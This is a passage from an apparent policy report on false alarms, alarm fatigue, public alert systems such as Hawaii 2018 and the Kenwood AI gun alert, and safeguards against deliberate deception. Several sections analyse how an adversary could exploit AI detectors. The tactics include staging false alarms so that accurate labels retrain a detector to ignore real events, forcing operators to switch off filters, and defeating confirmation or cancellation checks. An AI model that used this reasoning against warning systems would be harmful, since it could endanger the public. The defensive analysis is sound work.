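| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The slowdown on the general ward came mostly from a minority of very long delays. The median observed response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30, at 8.3 minutes compared with 9.8. But a quarter of alarms in the noisiest group took more than 57 minutes to get a response, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest. An adversary would need only one such delay, and an average response time can hide it.

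The study was too small to account for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may also be busier, so the alarms might not have caused the delay.

A larger study by the same team did not find the effect again. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed the care of 100 children by 38 nurses and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. This time, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Other circumstances did:

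| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
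| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

These nurses judged which alarms were likely to matter and responded almost nine times faster to the type that could mean imminent death. This is a sensible way to handle accidental false alarms, but an adversary could exploit it by making the alarm for a real emergency resemble the kind that people have learned to leave until later.

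The second study does not rule out alarm fatigue over longer periods. Every nurse on these wards had heard many false alarms, so the researchers could not compare them with nurses who had not. In HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the researchers suggest that long-term exposure may matter more than the past few hours. The faster responses of new nurses fit that explanation, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising harmless alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue.

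### Whether fewer alarms improve the response

If false alarms weaken the response, removing some should restore it. Hospitals can cut the number. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a US study in which staff widened the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15 percent. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43 percent without evident harm to patients. It is harder to show that people then respond better to the remaining alarms.

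In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) trained nurses in two Israeli intensive-care units to set alarm limits, which only doctors had done before. Most nurses said they felt more confident about setting limits, but staff reactions to alarms changed little. Observers counted any reaction, even looking up, and the share of alarms that got one rose from 65 to 69 percent in the children's unit and stayed at 50 percent in the adult unit.

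Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, 2026) placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive-care unit in Istanbul. Over 15 days, response times in that unit fell by 15 to 23 percent, but they barely changed in three comparison units. The researchers assigned whole units, and not at random, so other differences between the units could explain the result. For the most urgent alarms, the average response time fell from 13 to 10 seconds, but the comparison units had no such alarms during the observation periods.

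The study with the strongest design, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial in 18 Melbourne hospital wards. It examined alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to move. An earlier study had found that 52 percent of these alarms were false. Wards switched at randomly chosen times from their usual practice to using either fewer alarms or none. Before the trial, hospital managers and clinicians decided they would accept an increase of up to 2 falls per 1,000 days of patient care.

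The wards that used fewer alarms narrowly met this limit, with a statistical upper bound on the increase of almost exactly 2. For wards told to remove the alarms completely, the upper bound was 3.68, so the trial could not establish that removal was safe. Many wards did not fully follow their instructions, which makes both results less certain. The trial measured falls, not nurses' responses, so it supports removing low-value alarms but does not show that staff paid more attention to the rest.

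A wider review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. Some programmes reduced noise and alarms, but it was uncertain which worked best or whether the improvements lasted. The case for better filters in missile warning therefore rests more on saving operators' time than on proof that operators will respond faster to a real launch.

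### Tornado warnings and air traffic control

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place, which let economists test whether frequent false alarms lead to more casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other factors. Where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

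This is the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, but it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter knew how many people died but not how people responded to the warnings. Places with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that their analysis did not account for.

Surveys of what people did give conflicting answers. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on a survey that asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, whether they had taken protective action. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people acted, but it did not predict how common they believed false alarms to be. This is puzzling because people are unlikely to lose trust over a false-alarm rate they have not noticed. Repeated warnings might affect habits without people keeping count, or some other feature of these counties might explain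 the difference in behaviour.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys with more than 4,000 respondents in the southeastern United States. It found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had taken shelter. But about 30 percent of the data came from counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average ratio was about 87 percent, so the study offers little evidence about people who are used to accurate warnings. It also relied on what respondents remembered and chose to report.

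The disagreement has practical consequences because forecasters have acted on the fear of false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported Simmons's view that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning in recent years rather than become more skilled. They issued fewer false alarms but also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Simmons and Sutter's figures suggest that this change has little net effect on deaths, because the harm from more false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal.

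The clearest case of frequent false alarms doing little harm comes from air traffic control. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a study of 495 alerts from live operations that had warned US controllers of two aircraft getting too close. About 45 percent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that any of these were genuine. These controllers did not respond more slowly either. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

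These controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could tell a false alert from a real one without relying on the system's reputation. The tornado surveys' respondents mostly lacked a second source of information like this. The students with the hard-to-read gauge could check too, but only slowly. False alarms seem to do the least harm when people can quickly check whether an alarm is real. An adversary who falsified both the alert and the radar picture would take that ability away from the controllers.

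### Air-raid alerts in wartime

People's response to alerts can weaken even when the danger is undeniably real. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from about 17 million mobile devices to measure how people moved after air-raid alerts. Early in the invasion, alerts caused large changes in movement across the country, but the response weakened over the following months.

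The researchers estimated that people's responses to the alerts had prevented 35 to 45 percent of the civilian casualties that would otherwise have occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided a further 8 to 15 percent of casualties in the later months. These figures come from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how many people would have died without alerts.

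Phone data are also an imperfect measure of safety. Someone sheltering in a hallway away from windows may barely move, and a phone left on a table does not move at all. The decline may not be alarm fatigue in the strict sense, since people who have lived with bombing for months may believe an alert and still accept the risk. The reason makes little difference to someone planning an attack, but it matters to the authorities, because more accurate alerts might regain the trust of people who no longer believe them without changing the behavior of those who are exhausted or resigned.

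Russia has triggered alerts in Ukraine without firing anything. Ukraine has often issued a nationwide alert when a Russian MiG-31K took off, because the aircraft can carry the Kinzhal missile, which is so fast that people would have very little time to take shelter after a launch. Many of these flights ended without a launch. Ukrainian officials have accused Russia of using some of them to wear people down, though a training flight would look the same from the ground. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that a Russian factory was mass-producing unarmed decoy drones to fly alongside armed ones. The decoys were meant mainly to waste Ukraine's air-defence ammunition, but they can also send people to shelters.

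Neither tactic requires access to a computer or an AI model. The detector correctly reports a real aircraft, and officials issue an alert because they cannot safely wait to see what the aircraft does. No published study appears to have measured how much these flights reduced people's response to later attacks.

Israel has tried to limit unnecessary alarms by dividing the country into more than a thousand small alert zones, so that a rocket sets off sirens only near its predicted path. People therefore take shelter less often for rockets that land elsewhere. However, this also makes the alerts depend more on the software that predicts the path, since an error of a few kilometres could leave people in danger without a warning.

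### How an adversary could use repeated false alarms

Thieves used this method, without AI, against an ordinary burglar alarm when they stole paintings by Picasso and Mondrian from the National Gallery in Athens in January 2012. According to police accounts at the time, they had repeatedly set off an alarm earlier that night, and the guard switched part of the system off after finding nothing.

A simple calculation suggests how many false alarms an attacker might need. Suppose people judge the next alarm by the share of past alarms that were real, and begin as if they had experienced one real alarm and one false one. After *n* more false alarms, they will put the chance that the next one is real at 1 / (*n* + 2). If responding costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in a real event, it is worth responding only while

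1 / (*n* + 2) > *C* / *L*

If the loss from ignoring a true alarm is 20 times the burden of responding, people should stop responding after 18 false alarms. If it is 1,000 times the burden, they should stop after 998. People should therefore tolerate many more false alarms when the response is easy, such as walking to a shelter, than when it is disruptive, such as closing a port or calling up an army.

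People do not usually calculate this way. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought a real event was. After eight false alarms in the example, the chance that the next one is real is 1 in 10. Someone weighing costs and losses would still respond every time, but someone who behaved like the people in the experiments might respond to only 1 in 10. An attacker could then benefit long before the warnings stopped being worth acting on.

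The attacker may not need to change anyone's attitude. If false alarms lead operators to raise the threshold, mute a sensor or filter out a certain kind of signal, the system will suppress the real alarm later. The tornado forecasters' higher threshold shows that officials respond to false alarms in this way, though nobody was manipulating them. An AI detector could start suppressing real alarms without anyone deciding that it should. Operators might label each staged event as false and later use those labels to retrain the detector, which would then learn to ignore real events that look the same. Every label would be accurate, so a check for mislabelled data would find nothing wrong.

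Repeating false alarms is also risky for the attacker, because each one gives investigators another chance to find the cause, especially where such alarms are rare. USGS examined the data behind its false Nevada earthquake within weeks, and the US military began looking for the faulty chip after a six-second false display. Nobody could investigate 187 alarms per hospital bed per day this way. An attacker can therefore hide staged alarms most easily in a system that already produces many accidental ones.

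Being discovered could even defeat the attacker's purpose, because alarm fatigue depends on people believing that the false alarms are harmless. If they learn that someone is causing the alarms deliberately, each one becomes evidence that an adversary is interested in the system and may be preparing something. Operators therefore have a reason to record the cause of every false alarm, not just that it was false.

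### Israel's alerts before October 1973

Historians and strategists often use the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours to show how false alarms can leave a country more vulnerable to a surprise attack. Israel had a small regular army and relied on reservists, and calling them up took workers away from the economy. In spring 1973 it received warnings that Egypt planned to attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the warnings more seriously, and the army began a heightened alert called Blue-White. The alert lasted until August, and Egypt did not attack during that time.

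Egypt also called up and released its own reservists many times that year and regularly held exercises near the Suez Canal. When it began another large exercise on 1 October, Israeli military intelligence again considered war unlikely. Israel put its regular forces on high alert on 5 October but did not order a large mobilisation of reservists until the next morning. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

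Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, claimed in his memoirs that he had deliberately created the earlier scares. He also wrote that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, later said he had not mobilised in October because Sadat had already made him do it twice, at a cost of $10 million each time. This often-repeated story comes from Sadat himself, who had the most to gain from presenting the events as a masterly deception.

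Historians disagree about several parts of this episode. Some accounts suggest that Sadat seriously considered attacking in May but postponed the attack, in which case the spring warnings were not false when Israel received them. Calling Blue-White a full mobilisation is also misleading. Much of the effort went into forming new units and moving equipment closer to the fronts, which may have helped Israel in October.

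The strategist Michael Handel pointed out in 1977 that a correct warning can make itself look false. If a country prepares for an attack and the enemy therefore cancels it, observers cannot easily tell whether the alarm was mistaken or the preparations worked. People who count it as a false alarm will trust the next warning less, even though the first may have saved them. None of the hospital or tornado studies had this problem, because they involved no enemy who could change plans in response to an alarm.

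The larger dispute is about how much the earlier alerts mattered. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on "the concept", intelligence officers' belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira and a few other senior officers bear much of the responsibility because they misled their superiors about the available intelligence. Israeli leaders also worried that mobilising could provoke a war or make Israel appear to have started one.

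The false alarm and the mistaken assumption probably reinforced each other. Zeira had doubted the warnings in May and events seemed to prove him right, which gave his doubts more weight in October. Hospital staff develop alarm fatigue from a sound they hear all day, but here one expensive alert may have been enough, because it changed whose judgement leaders trusted. Still, too many other factors were involved to conclude that Israel would have mobilised in time without the false alarm.

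### Which findings apply to rare warnings

Missile attack warnings are rare for the president and the public, but not for satellite operators. The Space Force's figure of 1,200 false alarms for every real event is worse than the ratio in the second Philadelphia study, where about 1 alarm in 235 needed action. The hospital findings are therefore relevant to these operators. They may learn to dismiss certain kinds of track quickly, and a few real ones may wait much longer than the average response time suggests.

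Other differences between their jobs probably help too. Assessing alarms is an operator's main task, while a nurse has to leave another patient to respond. A second operator checks the first one's judgement, and procedures require an answer within minutes. The air-traffic study suggests that trained staff who can see the underlying data may cope well with many false alarms. It is weaker evidence that staff who see only an AI system's conclusion would cope, because they would have to judge an alarm by how reliable they think the system is.

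Senior leaders do not get the daily exposure to alarms that causes alarm fatigue in hospitals. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, US officers held more than 3,700 routine conferences about possible missile events but only four Threat Assessment Conferences, too few for senior leaders to get used to alarms. The danger for them is closer to the 1973 case, in which one or two costly or embarrassing alerts could make leaders reluctant to act on the next.

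The results for the public are the hardest to apply. People in some areas get tornado warnings often enough to form habits, and Ukrainians have lived through thousands of air-raid alerts. Most people elsewhere have never received a missile warning, so the rate of false tornado warnings where they live is a poor guide to how they would respond to one. A single false alert, such as the accidental missile warning in Hawaii in 2018, might make people doubt the next one or might teach them where to shelter, and studies of frequent alarms cannot show which effect would be stronger.

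The laboratory finding that false alarms reduce compliance more than missed alarms do may also not hold for rare events. Students in the experiment saw every error within 30 seconds, and a missed alarm had almost no consequences for them. If a warning system failed to detect a real missile attack, survivors would be unlikely to trust it again when it gave no warning, even if it had produced few false alarms.

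## How public alerts are sent, checked and cancelled

A false report can harm the most people once officials turn it into a public alert, because phones, broadcasters and sirens then carry it to everyone within reach. The equipment that carries the alert can check who sent it, but not whether the danger exists. Withdrawing an alert is also slower and less reliable than sending one, and this was the main problem in Hawaii in 2018 and at a school near Baltimore in 2025.

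### From the sender to phones, broadcasters and sirens

In the United States, most official alerts to phones and broadcasters pass through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it and decides which state, local and federal agencies may use it. An alert goes through four steps:

1. An official at an authorised agency enters the type of emergency, the area, the wording and an expiry time in alerting software.
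2. The software puts the message into a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol, and adds a digital signature.
3. FEMA's servers check the signature, the format and whether this agency may send this kind of alert to this area.
4. The servers pass the alert to several networks at once.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes the two main networks as Wireless Emergency Alerts, which go to mobile phones, and the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts television and radio. Phone companies don't need a list of numbers because their towers broadcast the message to every compatible phone in the area.

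Sirens usually have separate controls. A city or county sets them off by radio or over its own network, often without involving FEMA. Many local governments also pay a commercial service to call, text or email residents who have signed up.

McGinnis (2018) explained in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that neither network lets phone companies or broadcasters decide that an alert is wrong. This saves time in a real emergency, but it also means that the sending agency makes the final judgement about whether an alert is true.

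### What authentication proves

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The sender keeps the private key secret, and the recipient holds the public one:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, message, signature)

If someone changes a single character of the message after signing, the check fails. A valid result therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these words, but that person may be an intruder who stole the key. The alert may also be false, because neither signing nor checking uses any information about an actual missile, earthquake or gunman.

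An adversary who manipulates an AI detector at the start of the warning chain can cause a false alert without stealing a signing key. If the detector's false report convinces an official, the official will sign the alert, and it will pass every later authenticity check because the signature is genuine. Where software issues alerts automatically, as in earthquake warning, it signs them based on the detector's output.

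Some parts of the US system lack even this protection. Broadcasters' equipment collects signed alerts from FEMA over the internet, but it also monitors other stations and is triggered by coded tones at the start of an alert. These tones are unsigned. In October 2014 a syndicated radio show played a recording of the tones from a national test three years earlier, and equipment in several states relayed them as a new alert. The show's owner, iHeart, paid a $1 million penalty for the incident, which was caused by carelessness rather than an attack.

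### The Hawaii missile alert of 13 January 2018

Hawaii's false missile alert was an accident, and AI played no part in it. The alert came from an authorised agency over equipment that worked as designed. MPR News (2018) reported that FCC investigators found the worker who sent it had mistaken a drill for a real attack. Early news reports had said the worker clicked the wrong item in a menu. The FCC published its *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018) three months after the alert.

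| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night-shift supervisor starts an unannounced drill by phoning the day shift's warning officers |
| 8:07 | One of the officers sends a live alert to the whole state |
| 8:09 | The governor learns that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency instructs the networks to stop repeating the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency announces on social media that there is no missile |
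| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, television and radio |

The supervisor's call imitated the one that the US military's Pacific Command would make in a real attack. According to McGinnis, the supervisor played a recording that contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" but also the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The officer who sent the alert later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. The FCC called the main error "a failure to hear and/or properly understand the instructions", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

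The day-shift supervisor could have corrected the officer but was not in the room. The night supervisor had mentioned the drill only minutes earlier, and the day supervisor assumed that the night shift would carry it out. The software also offered little protection, because its confirmation prompt did not spell out that the public would receive the alert.

The message read "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. All four national phone companies and most broadcasters transmitted it within seconds. A few stations did not relay it because nobody had set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. McGinnis told the Senate that these stations would forward them in future. That is the right fix for a real attack, but it would also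 have made these stations broadcast the false alert.

The agency allowed one person to send a missile alert alone. Only the officer who sent the alert believed the attack was real, so McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the mistake. This rule would be weaker against deliberate deception, because a forged military call or a manipulated AI assessment on a shared screen could convince both officers.

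The delay afterwards occurred because the agency had not prepared a correction. The instruction at 8:12 stopped the networks from sending the alert to more phones but displayed nothing on phones that had already received it, so people needed a new message telling them the first was false. The agency's drill checklist included no procedure for a correction, and staff had to write the message and confirm with FEMA which type of alert to use. The governor, David Ige, later said he had not known his Twitter password.

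The alert also made communication harder. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), published by a federation of US public-safety communications groups, reports that emergency calls failed to connect and that the agency had too few staff to answer all its phones. Hawaii's own review reported that key officials could not reach each other because the mobile networks were overloaded. The FCC agreed that congestion may have prevented some officials from reaching each other, but found no evidence that it stopped the agency from reaching local authorities or FEMA. Agency staff also had access to a priority phone service but did not report using it during the 38 minutes. The lack of a plan therefore explains the delay better than the overloaded phones do.

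The state had told residents to expect only 12 to 15 minutes between an alert and a missile's arrival. The first official correction took 13 minutes and reached only people who were checking social media or the news. A real missile would have landed long before phones displayed a correction, so most people who relied on phone alerts could have worked out by then that no missile was coming.

After the false alert, Hawaii required two people to approve every test and real alert, and a supervisor to oversee each drill. The state agency also prepared templates for corrections, asked its software supplier for improvements, suspended missile drills and got a new administrator. The FCC recommended that agencies everywhere keep test software separate from the live system and send corrections over the same networks as a false alert. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC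 also advised them to stop saying "This is not a drill" in drills.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police confronted teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over a gun alert that officials had already cancelled. An AI error triggered the alert, and nobody has suggested that anyone caused the error deliberately.

The school uses Gun Detect, made by the company Omnilert, which searches camera footage for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert staff review detections above a threshold before forwarding them. School safety officials then validate or cancel the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that only these officials are supposed to call the police through this process. Principals and other staff receive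 the same alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Like the intelligence report about the Chinese ship, the alert had lost its caveats as people passed it on. The phrase does not indicate that software had made the identification or that three people had rejected it.

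Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that the schools introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". No court has yet tested the students' claims. The table separates the allegations from what the inspector general, the school district and police video have established.

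| Question | Established by an investigation, official record or video | Alleged in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the alert? | The position, angle and movement of a student's hand, and a reflective object in it | The software identified a bag of Doritos as a gun with 90 percent confidence |
| Who checked it? | Two school officials and a police representative cancelled it within two minutes | Omnilert's reviewers had already missed the error and forwarded the alert |
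| Why did police come? | The principal reported the original alert and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds | The principal sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active |
| What did police do? | They ordered several people to the ground, and handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, 16 | They unlawfully handcuffed and searched all four students |
| How often is the system wrong? | Fewer than 1 percent of forwarded alerts required a call to police | More than 99 percent of alerts were false |

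According to the Baltimore Banner, the inspector general explained the principal's mistake by noting that the alert and its cancellation arrived in separate text messages. The alert included a link to a video, which the principal opened to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the second message. The report recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

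Video supports some of the students' account. WMAR-2 News described police footage of officers arriving with guns drawn and handcuffing Allen. Other details, such as there being at least six police cars, come from the complaint as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

The two accuracy figures in the last row of the table come from the same investigation but measure different things. Some alerts that needed no police response showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of these alerts were plain errors. Matthews also reports that Omnilert's monitoring had already removed 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. If both figures apply to the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects required a call to the police. A low figure is unsurprising where guns are rare, but it means that almost every alert that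 reaches a principal has to be cancelled reliably.

The inspector general also found that the software showed no bias, because it analyses objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The finding does not rule this out, because software can make more errors about one group without using race as an input, for example if it handles some skin tones or lighting poorly. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and a finding about the software does not settle that.

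Omnilert faces the opposite complaint in Nashville, Tennessee. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025 alleges that the system was running but did not detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. Raising the detection threshold to avoid false alarms like the one at Kenwood would make missed guns more likely.

The Kenwood findings suggest that someone could stage a false alarm with an ordinary shiny object held at the right angle. Human reviewers would probably reject it, as they did at Kenwood, unless it also convinced them. Someone who only wanted to send armed police to a school could more simply phone in a false report, a crime known as swatting.

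### Attacks on broadcasts, sirens and alert services

Attackers have interfered with public alerts several times, so far by breaking into ordinary equipment or imitating its signals. None of the three most prominent US cases is known to have involved AI.

In February 2013, a television station in Great Falls, Montana, broadcast an emergency alert saying that the dead were rising from their graves. Stations in Michigan broadcast similar messages. Intruders had reached the stations' alert equipment over the internet, and at least some of it still had the manufacturer's default password. FEMA's signing of alerts gave no protection because the intruders entered the system after that step, at the stations. The message was absurd enough to be recognized as a hoax, but the intruders could have used the same access to broadcast a believable evacuation order.

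Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, an attacker set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens. They sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and residents made some 4,400 calls to the 911 emergency line. The city said the attacker had used radio signals and had not entered its computer network, but it did not publish the exact method. Outside specialists suspected that someone had recorded the activation signal during a routine test and played it back, which works if the sirens accept any correct signal no matter when it was made. Dallas later added encryption.

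Dallas city staff could silence the sirens only by switching off the entire system. This ended the false alarm but briefly left the city with no sirens to warn people if a real tornado came. The guard at the Athens gallery had similarly left it less protected against the thieves.

The third attack stopped alerts instead of creating them. In November 2025, criminals used ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, against CodeRED. Local governments across the United States used this commercial service to contact residents. Its owner, Crisis24, abandoned the damaged system and moved customers to a new one. The new system used a backup that was months old, so it was missing people who had signed up since. Governments with another way to reach FEMA's system could still send alerts to phones, while others had to use social media or knock on doors.

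Any emergency alert that CodeRED failed to deliver during the outage was a missed alarm. The criminals apparently wanted money, so blocking alerts was a side effect. There appear to be no public reports of deaths from missed warnings. The criminals also stole contact details and passwords, which could help someone send residents convincing fake alerts.

Better authentication would have helped in Montana and Dallas, where equipment accepted commands from unauthorized people. It would not have kept CodeRED running after the attack or stopped the officer in Hawaii, who was authorized to send alerts.

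### Why a cancellation falls behind

Some people who receive an alert pass it on in ways the sender does not control, such as by screenshot or phone call. A cancellation sent to the original recipients may never reach the people they told. At Kenwood, the police who came to the school were acting on the principal's report, so someone had to tell them separately that the alert was no longer valid.

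Hawaii had no correction ready, so it first announced the error on a channel that many people were not watching. USGS similarly apologised on X, 39 minutes after ShakeAlert reported a false earthquake in Nevada. Kenwood's cancellation came quickly and by text message, as the alert had, but the principal overlooked it. The FCC's advice to correct a false alert over the same networks would have helped Hawaii but not Kenwood, which had already done this.

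The number of recipients matters too. Suppose that *n* people receive an alert, and each has a chance *p* of overlooking the cancellation and calling the police. If they act independently, then:

chance that a cancelled alert still brings a response = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each recipient independently had a 5 percent chance of acting on a cancelled alert, an invented figure, the chance that at least one of the 15 would act on it would be 54 percent. With five recipients, it would be 23 percent. But extra recipients also make it less likely that everyone will miss an alert about a real gun, so no number of recipients minimizes both risks. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

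The district could also give dispatchers and officers more information about alerts. *Omnilert*, a web page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. It also proposes telling officers when a call started with an AI alert. These proposals come from one side in the lawsuit, but they address the failure directly, because a dispatcher who looks up the status does not depend on a principal having noticed a text message. The check would have to take only seconds, since any delay would be dangerous in a real shooting.

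The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule would have stopped the police response at Kenwood, but it would also make it easier for someone who forged a cancellation, or tricked the reviewers into issuing one, to hold back help during a real attack. Requiring all the reviewers to agree before cancelling an alert would prevent an adversary from getting it cancelled by deceiving only one of them, but a false alert would then stand if even one reviewer was absent.

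A signature on an "all clear", like one on an alert, proves who sent the message but not that it is correct. If the sender relied on a manipulated AI assessment, people may leave their shelters while they are still in danger. A mistaken cancellation can do more harm than a slow one when sheltering causes little disruption and the threat could be deadly. Officials therefore have a reason to check before sending an "all clear", even though checking prolongs the effects of a false alert.

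## Which safeguards still work when the fault is deliberate

Many safeguards in warning systems were added in response to accidental failures. An adversary can study them in advance, plan around them and sometimes use them, for example by forging a cancellation. The table shows where each safeguard has worked, whether it assumes the fault is accidental, and how an attacker could use it to delay or hide a real alarm. None of the real incidents in the table is known to have involved an attack on an AI component.

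| Safeguard | Where it has worked | Does it assume an accident? | How it could delay or hide a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data outside the AI's path | US officers used direct sensor feeds to reject false attacks in November 1979 and June 1980 | Partly: it exposes a false summary, but not a deceived sensor | Falsified raw data can make a correct AI warning look wrong |
| Separately built confirmation | In October 1979 no second radar supported a false missile track | Partly: it fails if the attacker deceives both sources | Silencing one source leaves a real attack unconfirmed |
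| Two-person approval | Several reviewers rejected the Baltimore County gun alert, although police still came | Mostly: it catches one person's mistake, but not false evidence that both people share | Misleading either approver can block a real alert |
| Separation of test and live data | Known mainly from failures: test data passed as real three times in 1979 and 1980 | Yes: it stops stray test data, but not an intruder | An intruder could label a real attack as a test |
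| Reversible first steps | US bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 and shut them down again | No: they limit harm even if nobody recognises the deception | Repeated false alarms can make crews slower to respond |
| Provenance on every claim | In 2026 officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the boarding of a Chinese ship | Partly: it exposes unsupported claims, but not planted sources | Missing or altered records can discredit a true report |
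| Adversarial testing | In experiments, it revealed defences that failed once the attacker adapted | No | Leaked results would show an attacker what the detector misses |
| Drills with false and missing alarms | In a small experiment, people who had experienced an aid's failures checked it more carefully | Only if the scenarios do | Staff may mistake a real attack for a drill |

Reversible steps are the most robust of these safeguards, but they can alarm the other side and are not always available, since an interceptor missile can't be recalled. The other safeguards are useful mainly if they give people evidence the attacker has not tampered with.

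### Evidence that does not pass through the AI

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that decision-makers should always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that a warning system should still function if its AI fails. Both are difficult in missile warning, where nobody could examine the raw measurements behind each of the more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. A direct feed of those measurements is realistic only for the few alarms that could lead to serious action, and only if some staff regularly practise reading it.

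Running the system without AI could overload operators. Switching off a filter as good as the one the Space Force tested would leave them with five times as many false tracks. An attacker might make the filter misbehave shortly before a launch to force operators to switch it off. Dallas had a similar problem in 2017, when staff could stop false siren alarms only by shutting down the siren system, which also stopped real warnings. A manual fallback needs enough trained people to handle the extra work.

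Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would make poisoning harder, because an attacker would have to corrupt every dataset to mislead all the algorithms. It would not help against a decoy in front of a sensor they all rely on.

When a warning needs confirmation from a second sensor, an attacker can hide a launch by silencing that sensor, but only if officers hear nothing until both sensors agree. If officers see the first report immediately and need confirmation only to retaliate, the attacker can delay retaliation but cannot hide the warning.

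Provenance helps people find the original evidence quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes Section 6602 of the annual US defence act, under which intelligence agencies document their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, data provenance and testing. This is useful, but officials checking the report about the Chinese ship needed to know which intercept supported a particular sentence, and a record of the data behind a system does not show that.

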